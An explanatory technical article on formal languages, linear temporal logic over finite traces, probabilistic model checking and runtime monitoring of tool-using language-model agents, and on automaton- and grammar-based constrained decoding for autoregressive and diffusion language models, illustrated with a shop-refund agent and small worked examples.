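# Formal specification and model checking of language-model outputs, plans and behaviour

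## Language models, formal languages and temporal logic

Formal specification uses a notation with an exact meaning, such as an automaton, a grammar or a temporal logic, to describe what a system may do. A model-checking algorithm exhaustively searches a mathematical model of the system and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a run that violates it. Computer scientists first developed both methods for concurrent programs, hardware and communication protocols. Researchers now apply them to the text that language models write and to the plans and actions of agents, which are language models that call software tools. Some also try to apply them to the language model itself, which is harder.

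### Next-token probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and does the same for a special end-of-sequence symbol that stops the text. A separate procedure then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same text each time, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities and can give different texts.

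The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, including the step at which it ends:

p(y₁y₂…yₙ) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(yₙ | y₁…yₙ₋₁) · p(end | y₁…yₙ)

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023), a set of university lecture notes, gives a toy example in which "The" has probability 0.04 as a first word, "best" has probability 0.13 after "The", and stopping there has probability 0.22. The complete text "The best" therefore has probability 0.04 · 0.13 · 0.22 = 0.001144. Without the last factor, the product is 0.0052, which is the total probability of all texts that begin with "The best". This total is called the prefix probability, and a next-token probability is the ratio of two prefix probabilities, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains. So a next-token probability already includes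 every possible continuation, whether or not that continuation would satisfy a given rule.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, that ten equally likely endings can follow A, and that only one ending can follow B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.06, although the text starting with B has probability 0.4.

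A language model can also assign probability to sequences that never end. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads forever if its first toss is heads. Half of the probability goes to an infinite sequence, and the finite sequences share the other half. Deployed systems avoid this problem by capping the length of the output, but the cap can cut off a text before its last bracket closes, which is a problem when the output must be well-formed.

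### Formal languages and the machines that recognise them

A formal language is a set of strings over some alphabet. For example, the set {ab, ba} is a language over the symbols a and b, and so is the set of all even-length strings of those symbols. Nobody can list every string in an infinite language, so one needs a finite device that decides which strings belong.

The simplest such device is the finite automaton. It has finitely many states, some marked as starting and some as accepting, and moves between them as it reads symbols. One example in the lecture notes has states 1, 2 and 3, starts in 1 and accepts in 3. Reading a takes it from 1 to 2, reading b takes it from 1 to 3, reading b in state 2 leaves it in 2, and reading c takes it from 2 to 3. It accepts b, ac, abc, abbc and so on. It rejects ab because it ends in state 2, which is not accepting, and it rejects ca because state 1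 has no move for c. In constrained decoding, software runs an automaton alongside the language model and, at each step, masks the tokens that would break the constraint.

A finite automaton has no memory apart from its current state, so it cannot handle unlimited nesting. For example, it cannot recognize exactly the strings that have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton with ten states that reads eleven a's must have been in the same state after two different counts, and it will process any b's that follow in the same way for both. Matched brackets, program code and nested data formats pose the same problem.

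Context-free grammars can describe such strings. A grammar has rewriting rules, and a string belongs to the language if the rules can produce it from a start symbol. The two rules X → aXb and X → nothing are enough for the a's and b's. They produce aabb by rewriting X to aXb, then to aaXbb, and then removing the X. Context-free grammars correspond to pushdown automata. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a pile where it can add or remove items only at the top. To recognise aabb, it puts a marker on the stack for each a, removes one for each b, and accepts if the stack is empty at the end. It rejects aab because a marker is left over.

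Context-free grammars and pushdown automata describe exactly the same languages, a classic result that Cotterell and colleagues restate. They also note that every finite automaton has a deterministic equivalent, with at most one possible move at each point, but some context-free languages have no deterministic pushdown automaton. A checker for an arbitrary grammar may therefore have to track several possible stacks at once, which takes more computation.

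### Rules about the order of events

The symbols of a formal language can be events as well as characters. A string of events records what a system did and is called a trace. At each step of a trace, each atomic proposition, such as "the agent issues a refund", is either true or false. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a notation for rules about traces. It has the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" (written →), plus operators that refer to other steps.

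LTL originally assumes that traces are infinite, which suits an operating system much better than a customer chat. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines LTLf, the version for finite traces. It gives exact conditions for "next" and "until", and defines "eventually" and "always" from these. The fifth operator in the table, "weak until", is also derived, and the manual of PRISM, a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems, defines it in the same way.

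| Formula | Name | True at step i of a finite trace if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | there is a step i+1, and p is true there |
| F p | eventually | p is true at step i or at some later step |
| G p | always | p is true at step i and at every later step |
| p U q | until | q is true at some step j, where j is i or later, and p is true at every step from i up to j−1 |
| p W q | weak until | p U q is true, or G p is true |

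A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. The formula "p until q" requires q to hold at some point, but "p weak until q" does not. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) describes weak until as requiring p to hold until q does or until the end of time.

Most of the surprises with finite traces come from the end of the trace. The formula G(refund → X receipt) requires a receipt directly after each refund. If the last event is a refund, there is no next step, so X receipt is false and the trace breaks the rule. Some authors therefore add a second operator, weak next, which is always true at the last step; *LeanLTL* (2025) defines both operators. The formula G F log also changes meaning on finite traces. On infinite traces, it means that the system never stops logging for good. On finite traces, as De Giacomo and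 Vardi show, it means only that the last event is a log entry, since the last step must also have a log entry at or after it. An engineer who copies the formula from a textbook on infinite traces will therefore get a different rule.

LTLf is also weaker than finite automata. For example, no LTLf formula can check that a trace has an even number of steps, which an automaton with two states can do. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed a richer logic, LDLf, which is as expressive as finite automata and keeps the main reasoning problems in the same complexity class. LTLf is usually enough for rules that require one event to happen before another.

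Checking whether a given trace satisfies such a formula takes little computation, because a program can work backwards from the last step and note which parts of the formula are true at each step. Determining whether any trace satisfies a formula is much harder, and this is needed to detect rules that contradict each other. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that all known methods can take exponential time on the worst inputs. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that the problem becomes NP-complete if the length of the traces is limited. NP-complete problems also have no known fast method in general, though good solvers exist for many practical cases.

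### A customer-service agent

Take a language model that chats with the customers of a shop and can call three tools: one checks a customer's identity, one pays out a refund, and one writes an entry in the accounts. The shop wants no refund before an identity check, and wants the accounts to show every refund afterwards. With the propositions verify, refund and log, this becomes

(not refund W verify) and G(refund → F log)

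The left half is the identity rule and the right half is the logging rule. Ordering rules like the identity rule are common in this field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying and enforcing agent behaviour, uses the requirement that authentication come before data access as its example. The identity rule needs W rather than U because U would require the identity check to take place eventually, so a customer who only asked about opening hours would cause a violation.

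Here are three short traces, with one event per step.

| Trace | Identity rule | Logging rule |
|---|---|---|
| greet, verify, refund, log | holds | holds |
| refund, verify, log | fails | holds |
| verify, refund, log, refund | holds | fails |

In the first trace, "not refund until verify" is true because verify is true at step 2 and there is no refund at step 1. The logging rule also holds, because the only refund is at step 3 and a log entry follows at step 4. In the second trace, the refund comes at step 1, before any verification, so both "not refund until verify" and "always not refund" fail. The logging rule still holds because a log entry follows the refund. In the third trace, the log entry at step 3 follows the refund at step 2, but nothing follows the refund at step 4, so the logging rule fails.

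The formula may also allow more than the shop wants. The trace verify, refund, refund, log satisfies the logging rule even though it has only one log entry for two refunds. A single identity check at the start also permits refunds for the rest of the conversation, even to another person's account, because the proposition verify does not record whose identity the agent checked. More propositions or a richer logic can fix this. *LeanLTL* mentions one such logic, LTLfMT, which replaces the bare propositions with statements from an underlying theory, which could be arithmetic on amounts. But a person has to notice the gap first, because a checker has only the formula and cannot detect what it leaves out.

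### Safety and liveness

The identity rule is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) notes that a finite part of a trace is enough to prove that a safety formula has been violated. In the second trace, the single event "refund" violates the rule, and no later event can undo the violation.

The logging rule resembles a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. After the sequence verify, refund, log, refund, the rule is unfulfilled, but one more log entry would fulfil it. No finite part of an infinite trace can show that such a rule has been broken. When traces are finite, the end of the trace settles whether the rule was fulfilled, which is why De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not fully appropriate there. In practice, somebody must therefore decide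 when a conversation is over. If a customer leaves the chat window open overnight with a refund still unlogged, whether the agent has broken the rule depends on that decision.

### Branching and probability

An LTL formula describes one run at a time, and a system satisfies the formula if all of the system's runs do. LTL therefore cannot express some requirements about what is possible, such as "At every point, the agent could still hand the customer over to a human." A run in which no handover occurs neither proves nor disproves this requirement. De Giacomo and Vardi mention the same limit in planning, where linear-time logic can express that an action happened only when its precondition was true, but not that the action was available.

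Computation tree logic (CTL) adds two quantifiers over the runs that branch from a state: A, for all runs, and E, for at least one. The handover requirement becomes A G (E F handover). Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces these quantifiers with a probability threshold. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives the example P>0.92 (not illegal U goal), which means that the probability of reaching the goal without passing through an illegal state is above 0.92. Such formulas refer to a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

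For the agent, the most useful question is how probable a violation is. A run breaks the identity rule exactly when it reaches a refund with no identity check up to and including that moment, so the question is

P=? (not verify U (refund and not verify))

and the answer is a number, since PRISM accepts "=?" in place of a threshold. The logging rule fits less neatly. PCTL in the strict form that Katoen presents allows only one temporal operator directly inside each P, and G(refund → F log) has two. PRISM also accepts full LTL formulas inside P, which solves the problem at the price of a heavier computation.

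PCTL is attractive because the time needed to check it grows only polynomially with the size of the Markov chain and linearly with the size of the formula. But a language model conditions on its whole context, so each different text so far is in principle a different state, and researchers who build a Markov chain from a language model have to reduce it drastically. They also need to model the customer, whose behaviour has no known probabilities. Markov decision processes can do this by leaving the customer's choices open. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) note in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that such open choices can represent an adversarial environment, and that the checker then asserts a property only if it holds for every way of making them.

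### Model checking, monitoring and enforcement

A model checker works before anything runs. Hensel and colleagues write that it reports that a property holds, that it is violated, or that memory or time ran out, and that the first two results are reliable if the tool itself has no bugs. When a property fails, many tools also print a counterexample, a path that leads to the violation. These results apply only to the mathematical model supplied to the checker. If that model lets the agent call any tool at any time, the checker will find a one-step counterexample to the identity rule, in which the agent immediately calls refund. If the model instead includes a gateway that rejects refund calls until the identity check has succeeded, the rule holds on every path, whatever the language model does. This guarantee depends on the gateway and does not show how often the language model would try to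 issue a refund before the check.

A runtime monitor needs no model of the system. It reads a single trace as it unfolds and reports when the formula fails or can no longer fail. It checks only the conversations that take place, so it provides no evidence about whether the formula would hold in others.

Enforcement adds intervention to monitoring. The identity rule is simple to enforce because the software can block a refund call that would break it. The logging rule is harder because it is broken by an omission, so there is no single action to block. The software could write the log entry itself or refuse to close the conversation. Dantas and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate problem from verification and ask whether an intervention restores the safety of the whole task, since an agent stopped by the gateway may be stuck while the customer is still waiting.

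### Outputs, runs and models

People say of all these techniques that they "verify a language model", and the phrase covers claims about quite different objects.

One object to check is an output, which is a finished string. Running an automaton over the string determines whether it belongs to a formal language, such as the set of well-formed tool calls. This tests only the string's form, so the sentence "I have entered your refund in our accounts" can be well formed even if the agent never called the accounting tool.

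A plan or a run of actions can also be checked against a formula. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools, and count it as safe if the trace it produces satisfies the formula under LTLf semantics. Checking the plan in advance can give a different result from checking the run during or after execution. For example, the plan "verify, refund, log" may pass, but the identity check may then fail during the run. The result also depends on how events are mapped to propositions. If "verify" becomes true when the agent calls the identity tool, the formula allows a refund even after a failed check, so "verify" must become true only when the tool reports success.

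The last object to check is the model itself, which defines a probability distribution over outputs and runs. For a given prompt, the satisfaction probability is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that meet the constraint when nothing is blocked or masked. There are usually far too many outputs to add up, so one either estimates the sum from samples or tries to compute bounds on it. Samples can miss rare violations. For example, a model that breaks the identity rule in 3 percent of conversations has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 independent test conversations without a violation. The satisfaction probability also depends on the prompt and the decoding procedure. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so the probability is either 0 or 1, whereas the same model under sampling may break the rule one time in fifty.

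## Constraining output with finite automata

Constrained decoding with a finite automaton is a loop with one iteration per token. The constraint usually starts as a regular expression, a compact notation for the languages that finite automata recognise. For example, (foo)+d matches one or more copies of "foo" followed by a "d". The decoding software compiles the expression into an automaton and puts it in its start state.

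### The masking loop

For each token, the software then does the following:

1. It looks up the tokens that the automaton allows in its current state. This list is the mask.
2. It takes the language model's probabilities for the next token and sets those of all tokens outside the mask to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, greedily or by sampling.
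5. It moves the automaton along the characters of that token and starts again, unless the token was the end symbol.

*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) gives a formula for steps 2 and 3:

p_c(y | text so far) = p(y | text so far) · 1[y ∈ A(s)] / Z

Here A(s) is the mask in state s, the term 1[…] is 1 for tokens in the mask and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a model gives `f` a probability of 0.10, `oo` 0.05, `foo` 0.20, `for` 0.40, `food` 0.10 and the end symbol 0.15, and that the mask allows only `f`, `foo` and `food`. Then Z is 0.40, and the new probabilities are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The mask has excluded `for`, which was the most probable token. Dividing by Z at each step also changes the relative probabilities of whole outputs.

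The mask depends only on the automaton's current state, so the software can compute all the masks before generation starts.

### From characters to tokens

A regular expression describes characters, but a language model writes tokens, which may not line up with the units of the syntax. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, give the example of the function call `foo(x="bar")`. A parser treats the variable `x`, the equals sign and the string as separate units, but a model may have a single token `x="` that covers the first two and the opening quotation mark of the third. The software must work out whether the regular expression allows the whole token at that point.

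Their running example is the expression (foo)+d with a vocabulary of five tokens: f, oo, foo, for and food. The character automaton starts in state 0, reads f to reach state 1, o to reach state 2 and another o to reach state 3. From there, f leads back to state 1, and d leads to state 4, the only accepting state.

A simple decoder would test the whole vocabulary against the automaton at every step, which for GPT-2 means 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, do this work in advance. Their algorithm takes each token, starts it in every state that can read its first character, and follows the automaton through the other characters. If the automaton reaches the end of the token, the algorithm adds the token to the list for the starting state. The token oo, for example, can start in states 1 and 2. From state 1 it leads to state 3,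 so it goes on the list. From state 2, the first o leads to state 3, which cannot read another o. The token for fails everywhere because no state reads an r. The result is an index from states to tokens:

| State | Text read so far | Allowed tokens and next states | Fewest tokens to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | f → 1, foo → 3, food → 4 | 1 |
| 1 | ends in f | oo → 3 | 2 |
| 2 | ends in fo | none | impossible |
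| 3 | ends in foo | f → 1, foo → 3, food → 4 | 1 |
| 4 | ends in d | end symbol only | 0 |

No token in this vocabulary ends in state 2, so generation never stops there. The last column matters when the output has a length limit. During generation, finding the right list takes constant time on average, regardless of vocabulary size.

Koo and colleagues get the same transitions from a finite-state transducer, which is a finite automaton that also writes output. Their transducer reads tokens and writes characters. For each token, it has a loop that leaves a central state, writes the token's characters one by one and returns. Composition, a standard operation, feeds the transducer's output into the character automaton and merges the two into one automaton that reads tokens. The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so it can be reused for every constraint, and a constraint's character automaton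 works with any model.

The merged automaton accepts every way of splitting a valid string into tokens. It accepts "foofood" as foo, food and also as f, oo, food, and each further "foo" doubles the number of splits. Forbidding some splits can change the output. In a constructed example from Koo and colleagues, a model gives the call foo(123) a probability of 0.4 in one split and 0.2 in another, and gives bar(456) probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If the software bans tokens that cross the boundary between a name and a bracket, only the 0.2 and 0.3 versions remain, so bar(456) becomes the more probable call, although foo(123) was more probable before the ban.

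Allowing every split also has a drawback, because models train mostly on the tokenizer's standard split. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) compared ways of splitting the text that the format dictates, using six data-extraction tasks and the model Qwen3.5-2B. With the tokenizer's own split, 95 percent of the values agreed with the model's unconstrained answers. With arbitrary splits, 93 percent did, and one output had "Just-Luc Moreau" instead of "Jean-Luc". The difference is small and comes from a small test. Berglund and colleagues (2024) built an automaton that accepts only standard splits, and Koo and colleagues point out that it could be adapted to replace their own transducer.

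A wildcard such as "any character except a digit" fits almost every token, so some states get nearly as many outgoing moves as the vocabulary has tokens, often more than 100,000. Koo and colleagues replace these moves with a single one that carries a precomputed mask, for instance all tokens without a line break. A user can then ask for the heading "Summary:" followed by three to five bullet points of free text. When a token fits both an ordinary move and a wildcard move, the software takes the ordinary one. Both readings are valid, so the output still matches the expression, but this choice can rule out valid continuations. Koo and colleagues report that it has worked well, since a delimiter such as a line break usually marks where a wildcard ends.

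### Time and memory

Compilation used to be the slow part. Koo and colleagues timed their system against version 0.0.34 of Outlines, the software library that implements Willard and Louf's method. Outlines took tens of seconds to compile a constraint for a small record in JSON, a common text format for data with named fields, and a few seconds for simpler expressions. Their system, which uses composition, took a few milliseconds for the record and some hundreds of microseconds for the simpler expressions. They attribute the gain mainly to a highly optimised library for transducers. After compilation, applying the constraint took tens of microseconds per token in Outlines and a few microseconds in their system, but running the language model takes several orders of magnitude longer, so users would hardly notice the difference. Outlines may have become faster since 2024. Fast compilation makes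 it practical for an application to send a new constraint with each request.

A full table of next states can also take too much memory. According to Asadulaev, with a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, the table takes 77 MB for an automaton with 104 states and 1.5 GB for one with 1,970. His software stores only the automaton and recomputes the mask on the graphics processor at each step, which takes 7 to 18 microseconds, compared with 7 to 15 milliseconds for a model run. The software needs 1 MB for the larger automaton, plus 2.9 MB shared by all constraints. The existing library llguidance also avoids full tables and needs less than 0.5 MB for the same constraint, plus 153 MB of shared memory, but it failed to compile one tool-call format with 1,106 states.

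Under greedy decoding, software can often avoid masking. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) includes a proof that masked and unmasked generation produce the same tokens until the mask rejects one, provided the model's scores are identical in both cases and ties always break the same way. The software can therefore generate text without a mask, check it afterwards and regenerate only from the first rejected token.

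### What the mask guarantees

Koo and colleagues prove that their merged automaton accepts a sequence of tokens if and only if the text it spells matches the regular expression. This theorem is about complete sequences, so the decoding loop also needs a rule for when the model may stop. For example, the mask allows the token foo, which takes the automaton to state 3, but "foo" alone does not match (foo)+d. If the model stopped there, the output would break the constraint. The software must therefore mask the end symbol in all states except accepting ones.

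The text is guaranteed to match the expression if the software applies a correct mask at every step and allows the end symbol only in accepting states, and if generation stops because the decoder picked the end symbol. This holds for any language model. Koo and colleagues asked two Gemma models to answer science questions in a prescribed format. Without the constraint, 9 percent of the smaller model's responses and 65 percent of the larger model's had the right format, and with it, all of them did.

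Output that satisfies a constraint can still be factually wrong. Willard and Louf asked a version of GPT-2 when Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it generated the claim that he was born "in about 1895" near Paris. When they allowed only four-digit years beginning with 19, it produced 1952, which fits the required format, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on constraining program code, defines two properties of constrained decoding. A decoder is sound if every text it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if it has a nonzero probability of returning each text that does. Similarly, the check that runs on unfinished text is sound if every beginning it accepts can still become a valid text, and complete if it accepts every such beginning. A decoder that also tests the finished text is sound even if the earlier check accepts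 beginnings that cannot become valid, although it may waste time on them. If the earlier check rejects beginnings that can become valid, the decoder may be unable to produce some valid texts.

Greedy decoding cannot be complete when several texts are valid, because it returns only one of them. Nagy and colleagues therefore also define completeness relative to a decoding strategy. Under this definition, constrained decoding must return each valid text with at least the probability that the same strategy would give it without the constraint. They prove that two common sampling methods that consider only the most probable tokens meet this definition if the check on unfinished text is complete. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial texts, can fail to meet it. When the mask removes one partial text, another takes its place, and a continuation of the replacement may score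 higher than the valid text that the unconstrained search would have returned.

### Dead states

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and as dead otherwise. A text that enters a dead state can never become valid, so the mask should allow only tokens that lead to live states.

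These paths must consist of tokens. Suppose the example vocabulary also contained the token fo, which leads from state 0 to state 2. In terms of characters, state 2 is live, since "od" would complete "food". But the vocabulary has no token o or od, and oo does not fit, so the mask in state 2 is empty and generation stops with an invalid text. To prevent this, the software can delete every state of the merged automaton from which no sequence of tokens leads to acceptance, which removes fo from the mask at the start. Many real vocabularies contain a token for every byte, so the model can spell out any valid ending.

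Completeness also depends on the vocabulary. Koo and colleagues note that if a constraint allows hexadecimal numbers but the tokens cover only the digits 0 to 9, the model cannot write numbers that contain letters.

### Finishing within a token limit

Once the dead states are removed, every unfinished text can still become valid, but the model may never finish it. In the example, it can write foo repeatedly. If it always chose foo with probability 0.8 and food with probability 0.2, about 11 percent of its outputs would be incomplete after ten tokens. The usual cap on output length can therefore cut off a text even though the mask allowed every token. Removing dead states enforces something like a safety property, whereas reaching the end is closer to a liveness property.

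Several methods from 2026 build the token limit into the mask. Asadulaev's software computes in advance the fewest tokens needed to finish from each state (the last column of the table above). It then allows a token only if a valid ending still fits within the limit. With a limit of three tokens, not counting the end symbol, the model may begin with f, because state 1 needs two more tokens and two are left. After f and oo, only one token is left, so the mask allows only food. With a limit of two, the mask forbids f from the start. Asadulaev proves that this rule gives a valid output under every limit that permits one, and that any less restrictive rule fails under some such limit.

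He tested the rule on JSON records with 90 combinations of task and token limit. All 90 outputs were valid, compared with 3 without the rule, but some had lost much of their content. With a limit of 320 tokens, one record of a conference listed three attendees. With a limit of 48, it listed one, whose name was "Dr.", and with a limit of 32, the venue and city were empty strings and the list of attendees was empty. A program can read this last record without an error but cannot detect that the source text named a venue. For some uses, a truncated record that causes an error would be safer.

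*TruncProof* (2026) applies a similar mask to JSON and related grammars. It guarantees that any token it allows can still lead to a valid ending within the limit, but its definition lets it block some tokens that could do so too. The mask does not ensure that the content makes sense, so the method adds search strategies to look for better outputs. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) combines the distance to the nearest valid ending with beam search.

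The decoder in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* instead always keeps one complete, verified ending in reserve. It departs from this ending only when the model ranks another token higher and that token has a verified ending of its own. So if the decoder can find one valid output within the limit before it starts generating, it will always finish with a valid output and never have to take back a token.

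### Text that the format dictates

In many states, only one continuation is possible. After the value of the name field, a JSON format may require a comma, the word "age" in quotation marks and a colon. In the example, only "oo" can follow the token f. The software can add such text without running the model. This saves time on a laptop, where a model run mostly consists of reading the model's weights from memory. Asadulaev measured that a run over eight tokens takes only 1.6 times as long as a run over one, so including the forced tokens in the next run adds little time.

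On Asadulaev's six extraction tasks, the software needed 226 model runs instead of 343 and wrote 31 percent of the tokens without a separate run. It finished in 1.89 seconds. The library llguidance can already skip forced text, and took 2.41 seconds when it did so and 3.34 seconds when it only masked tokens. Most of the advantage over llguidance's faster mode comes from computing the mask on the graphics processor, which shortens each run from 9.8 to 8.3 milliseconds. All measurements come from one laptop and one model family, and Asadulaev reports that the gain from skipping runs disappears when the machine processes 16 requests at once.

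### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blank positions. In each round, it predicts tokens for all the blanks at once, treating the positions as independent, then keeps some predictions and blanks the rest. The masking loop does not work here because the model does not write from left to right, so there is no completed prefix to determine which tokens the automaton allows next.

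Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, illustrate the problem with decimal numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a point can appear in either position, but ".." is not a number. If the model gives "1" and "." equal probability in both positions, sampling each position independently produces ".." a quarter of the time.

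Their algorithm samples from the model's predictions for that round, restricted to strings that the automaton accepts. It first works backwards. For each position i and state s, it computes B_i(s), the total probability of all ways to fill the positions after i that lead from s to acceptance. After the last position, this is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. For earlier positions, with a deterministic automaton,

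B_{i−1}(s) = Σ_v p_i(v) · B_i(next state after reading v in s)

where p_i(v) is the model's probability for token v in position i. The algorithm then goes forwards and picks each token with a probability proportional to p_i(v) times the value of B in the state it leads to. In the example, all strings that begin with "1" are valid, but only half of those that begin with a point are. The first symbol is therefore "1" with probability 2/3 and "." with probability 1/3, and after a point the second symbol must be "1". The three valid strings "11", "1." and ".1" each get a probability of one third, as they should.

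This sampling is exact within one round, but only if the automaton is deterministic. With a nondeterministic automaton, the algorithm gives extra weight to strings that the automaton can accept in several ways. Dang and Ermon tolerate this bias for database queries, where a deterministic automaton would be exponentially large. Sampling exactly from the diffusion model's distribution over all rounds, restricted to valid outputs, remains intractable.

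Going through the positions one by one in every round raised the time per output from 24.3 to 51.9 seconds on 200 function-calling tasks. Dang and Ermon therefore first sample the automaton's state in the middle of the text. The two halves are then independent, so the algorithm can split them again in parallel. With this change, an output took 25.4 seconds, 4 percent longer than without a constraint.

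The table shows accuracy in percent for the model Dream-7B, first without and then with the constraint.

| Task | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON, from real user requests | 63.9 → 71.5 | 22.3 → 69.0 |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 36.4 → 92.4 | 4.7 → 91.9 |
| Countdown, reaching a number by arithmetic | 53.6 → 100 | 35.2 → 100 |
| School mathematics with symbols | 39.9 → 40.2 | 15.0 → 38.0 |

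The automaton for Countdown allows only correct calculations that end in the target number, so a score of 100 was guaranteed and does not measure the model's ability. The Sudoku automaton enforces only the format and the digits already given, so the model still has to find the solution. In mathematics, the constraint covers only the form of the expressions, and accuracy with greedy decoding barely changes.

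An earlier method, DINGO, finds the most probable valid string but cannot sample. Other decoders fill the positions independently, check whether the result can still become valid and try again if it cannot. They can handle richer grammars, but Dang and Ermon note that these decoders may find no valid output within a limited number of attempts.

The exact methods need a finite automaton of manageable size, but ordinary data formats can require one that is too large. The fields of a JSON object may come in any order, so to track which are still missing, the automaton needs a separate state for every set of fields already written. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that an automaton for k required fields can need at least 2^k states, which is 1,024 for ten fields and over a million for twenty. Earlier exact decoders avoided this by fixing the order of the fields. Their outputs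 were valid, but they could not produce valid records with the fields in any other order, so they were sound but incomplete.

DConstrain keeps a list of the fields already written and a stack of open objects outside the automaton. For each position in the format and each token, it compiles a small program that checks the list and stack only during generation. For example, a token of two closing braces closes an inner object and then the object around it. The program allows the second brace only if the outer object has all its required fields. Cao and colleagues compiled every format in a standard function-calling test this way, while a finite-state system they had optimised for comparison compiled between 71 and 86 percent. DiffusionGemma's accuracy on this test was 37 percent when the order of the fields was fixed and 82 percent when the model could choose it.

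## Constraining output with grammars and semantic rules

To check nested JSON, a finite automaton would need a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets. JSON has two kinds of bracket, curly for objects with named fields and square for lists, so ten open brackets can form 1,024 sequences. A pushdown automaton needs only a few states because it stores the open brackets on a stack.

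Many applications don't need a stack. Koo and colleagues point out that the set of all JSON texts is context-free, but the texts that fit one schema (a description of the fields and the type of each value) form a regular language if the schema limits the nesting. A schema that refers to itself, such as one for a comment whose replies are also comments, doesn't limit the nesting, but a cap on the length of the output does so indirectly. In 100 characters, for example, at most 50 a's can precede the same number of b's, so a finite automaton can check that the numbers match. Even with a cap, a pushdown automaton is usually much smaller than the finite one.

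### A stack at work

An example is the text `{"a":[1,{"b":2}]}`, an object that contains a list that contains another object. The table shows the stack at several points, with its top on the right, and ignores spaces.

| Text read so far | Stack | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | `{` | a field name or `}` |
| `{"a":` | `{` | a value |
| `{"a":[` | `{ [` | a value or `]` |
| `{"a":[1` | `{ [` | more of the number, a comma or `]` |
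| `{"a":[1,{` | `{ [ {` | a field name or `}` |
| `{"a":[1,{"b":2` | `{ [ {` | more of the number, a comma or `}` |
| `{"a":[1,{"b":2}` | `{ [` | a comma or `]` |
| `{"a":[1,{"b":2}]` | `{` | a comma or `}` |
| `{"a":[1,{"b":2}]}` | empty | the end of the text |

The automaton reads both the 1 and the 2 as numbers, but a different bracket may follow each. It finds the right bracket at the top of the stack.

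Tokens complicate this because a single token can contain several brackets. After the 2, the token `}]` is valid because it closes the inner object and then the list. The token `}}` is invalid, although it begins with the same bracket. The software has to check below the top of the stack to tell them apart.

Koo and colleagues solve this as they do for finite automata. They compose the pushdown automaton with their transducer from tokens to characters, and the result can add or remove several stack symbols in one move. Their system supports only grammars with a deterministic pushdown automaton. For any other grammar, it reports an error, and the grammar's author has to rewrite it. Deterministic grammars cover the syntax of most programming languages.

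### Fast masks despite an unlimited stack

A stack can grow without limit, so the software cannot compute a mask for every possible stack in advance, as it can for every state of a finite automaton. Testing all 128,000 of Llama 3.1's tokens at every step would take too long. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the tokens that the engine can accept or reject in advance from those whose validity depends on the stack.

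Their pushdown automaton has a small finite automaton for each grammar rule. When one rule refers to another, as the rule for objects refers to the rule for strings, the engine pushes the return position onto the stack and enters the other rule's automaton. The top of the stack is the current position within the current rule. If a token stays within this rule or enters another, that position alone determines whether the token is valid. The engine needs the rest of the stack only if the token goes past the end of the rule. Inside a string, for example, the token `refund` is always valid. The token `"}` ends the string and then closes an object, so it is valid only if the string is a value in an object.

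For Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, 1,134 tokens, less than 1 percent of the vocabulary, can't be accepted or rejected without checking the stack. Dong and colleagues reduce this number to 120 by computing in advance what text can follow each rule. For example, only a colon, comma, closing bracket or space can follow a JSON string, so the engine can reject the token `"s` without checking the stack.

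Almost every token is valid inside a string, and almost none is valid where the grammar requires a particular symbol, so the engine stores only the exceptions in each mask. This reduces the memory for the masks from 160 MB to 0.46 MB. If the text so far can be parsed in several ways, the engine keeps a stack for each and allows every token that fits at least one. It reads bytes rather than characters because some tokens contain only part of a character.

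The engine computes masks while the graphics processor runs the model, so most of the remaining mask computation adds no delay. Dong and colleagues report that the engine was up to 100 times faster per token than other engines of 2024, and that Llama 3.1 with structured output ran up to 80 times faster on an H100. These are best cases, and other engines may have improved since.

The library llguidance computes its masks during generation instead. Its lexer uses regular expressions to group characters into units such as strings and numbers, and its parser checks the order of these units. Most tokens lie within a single unit, so the lexer can usually check them without the parser.

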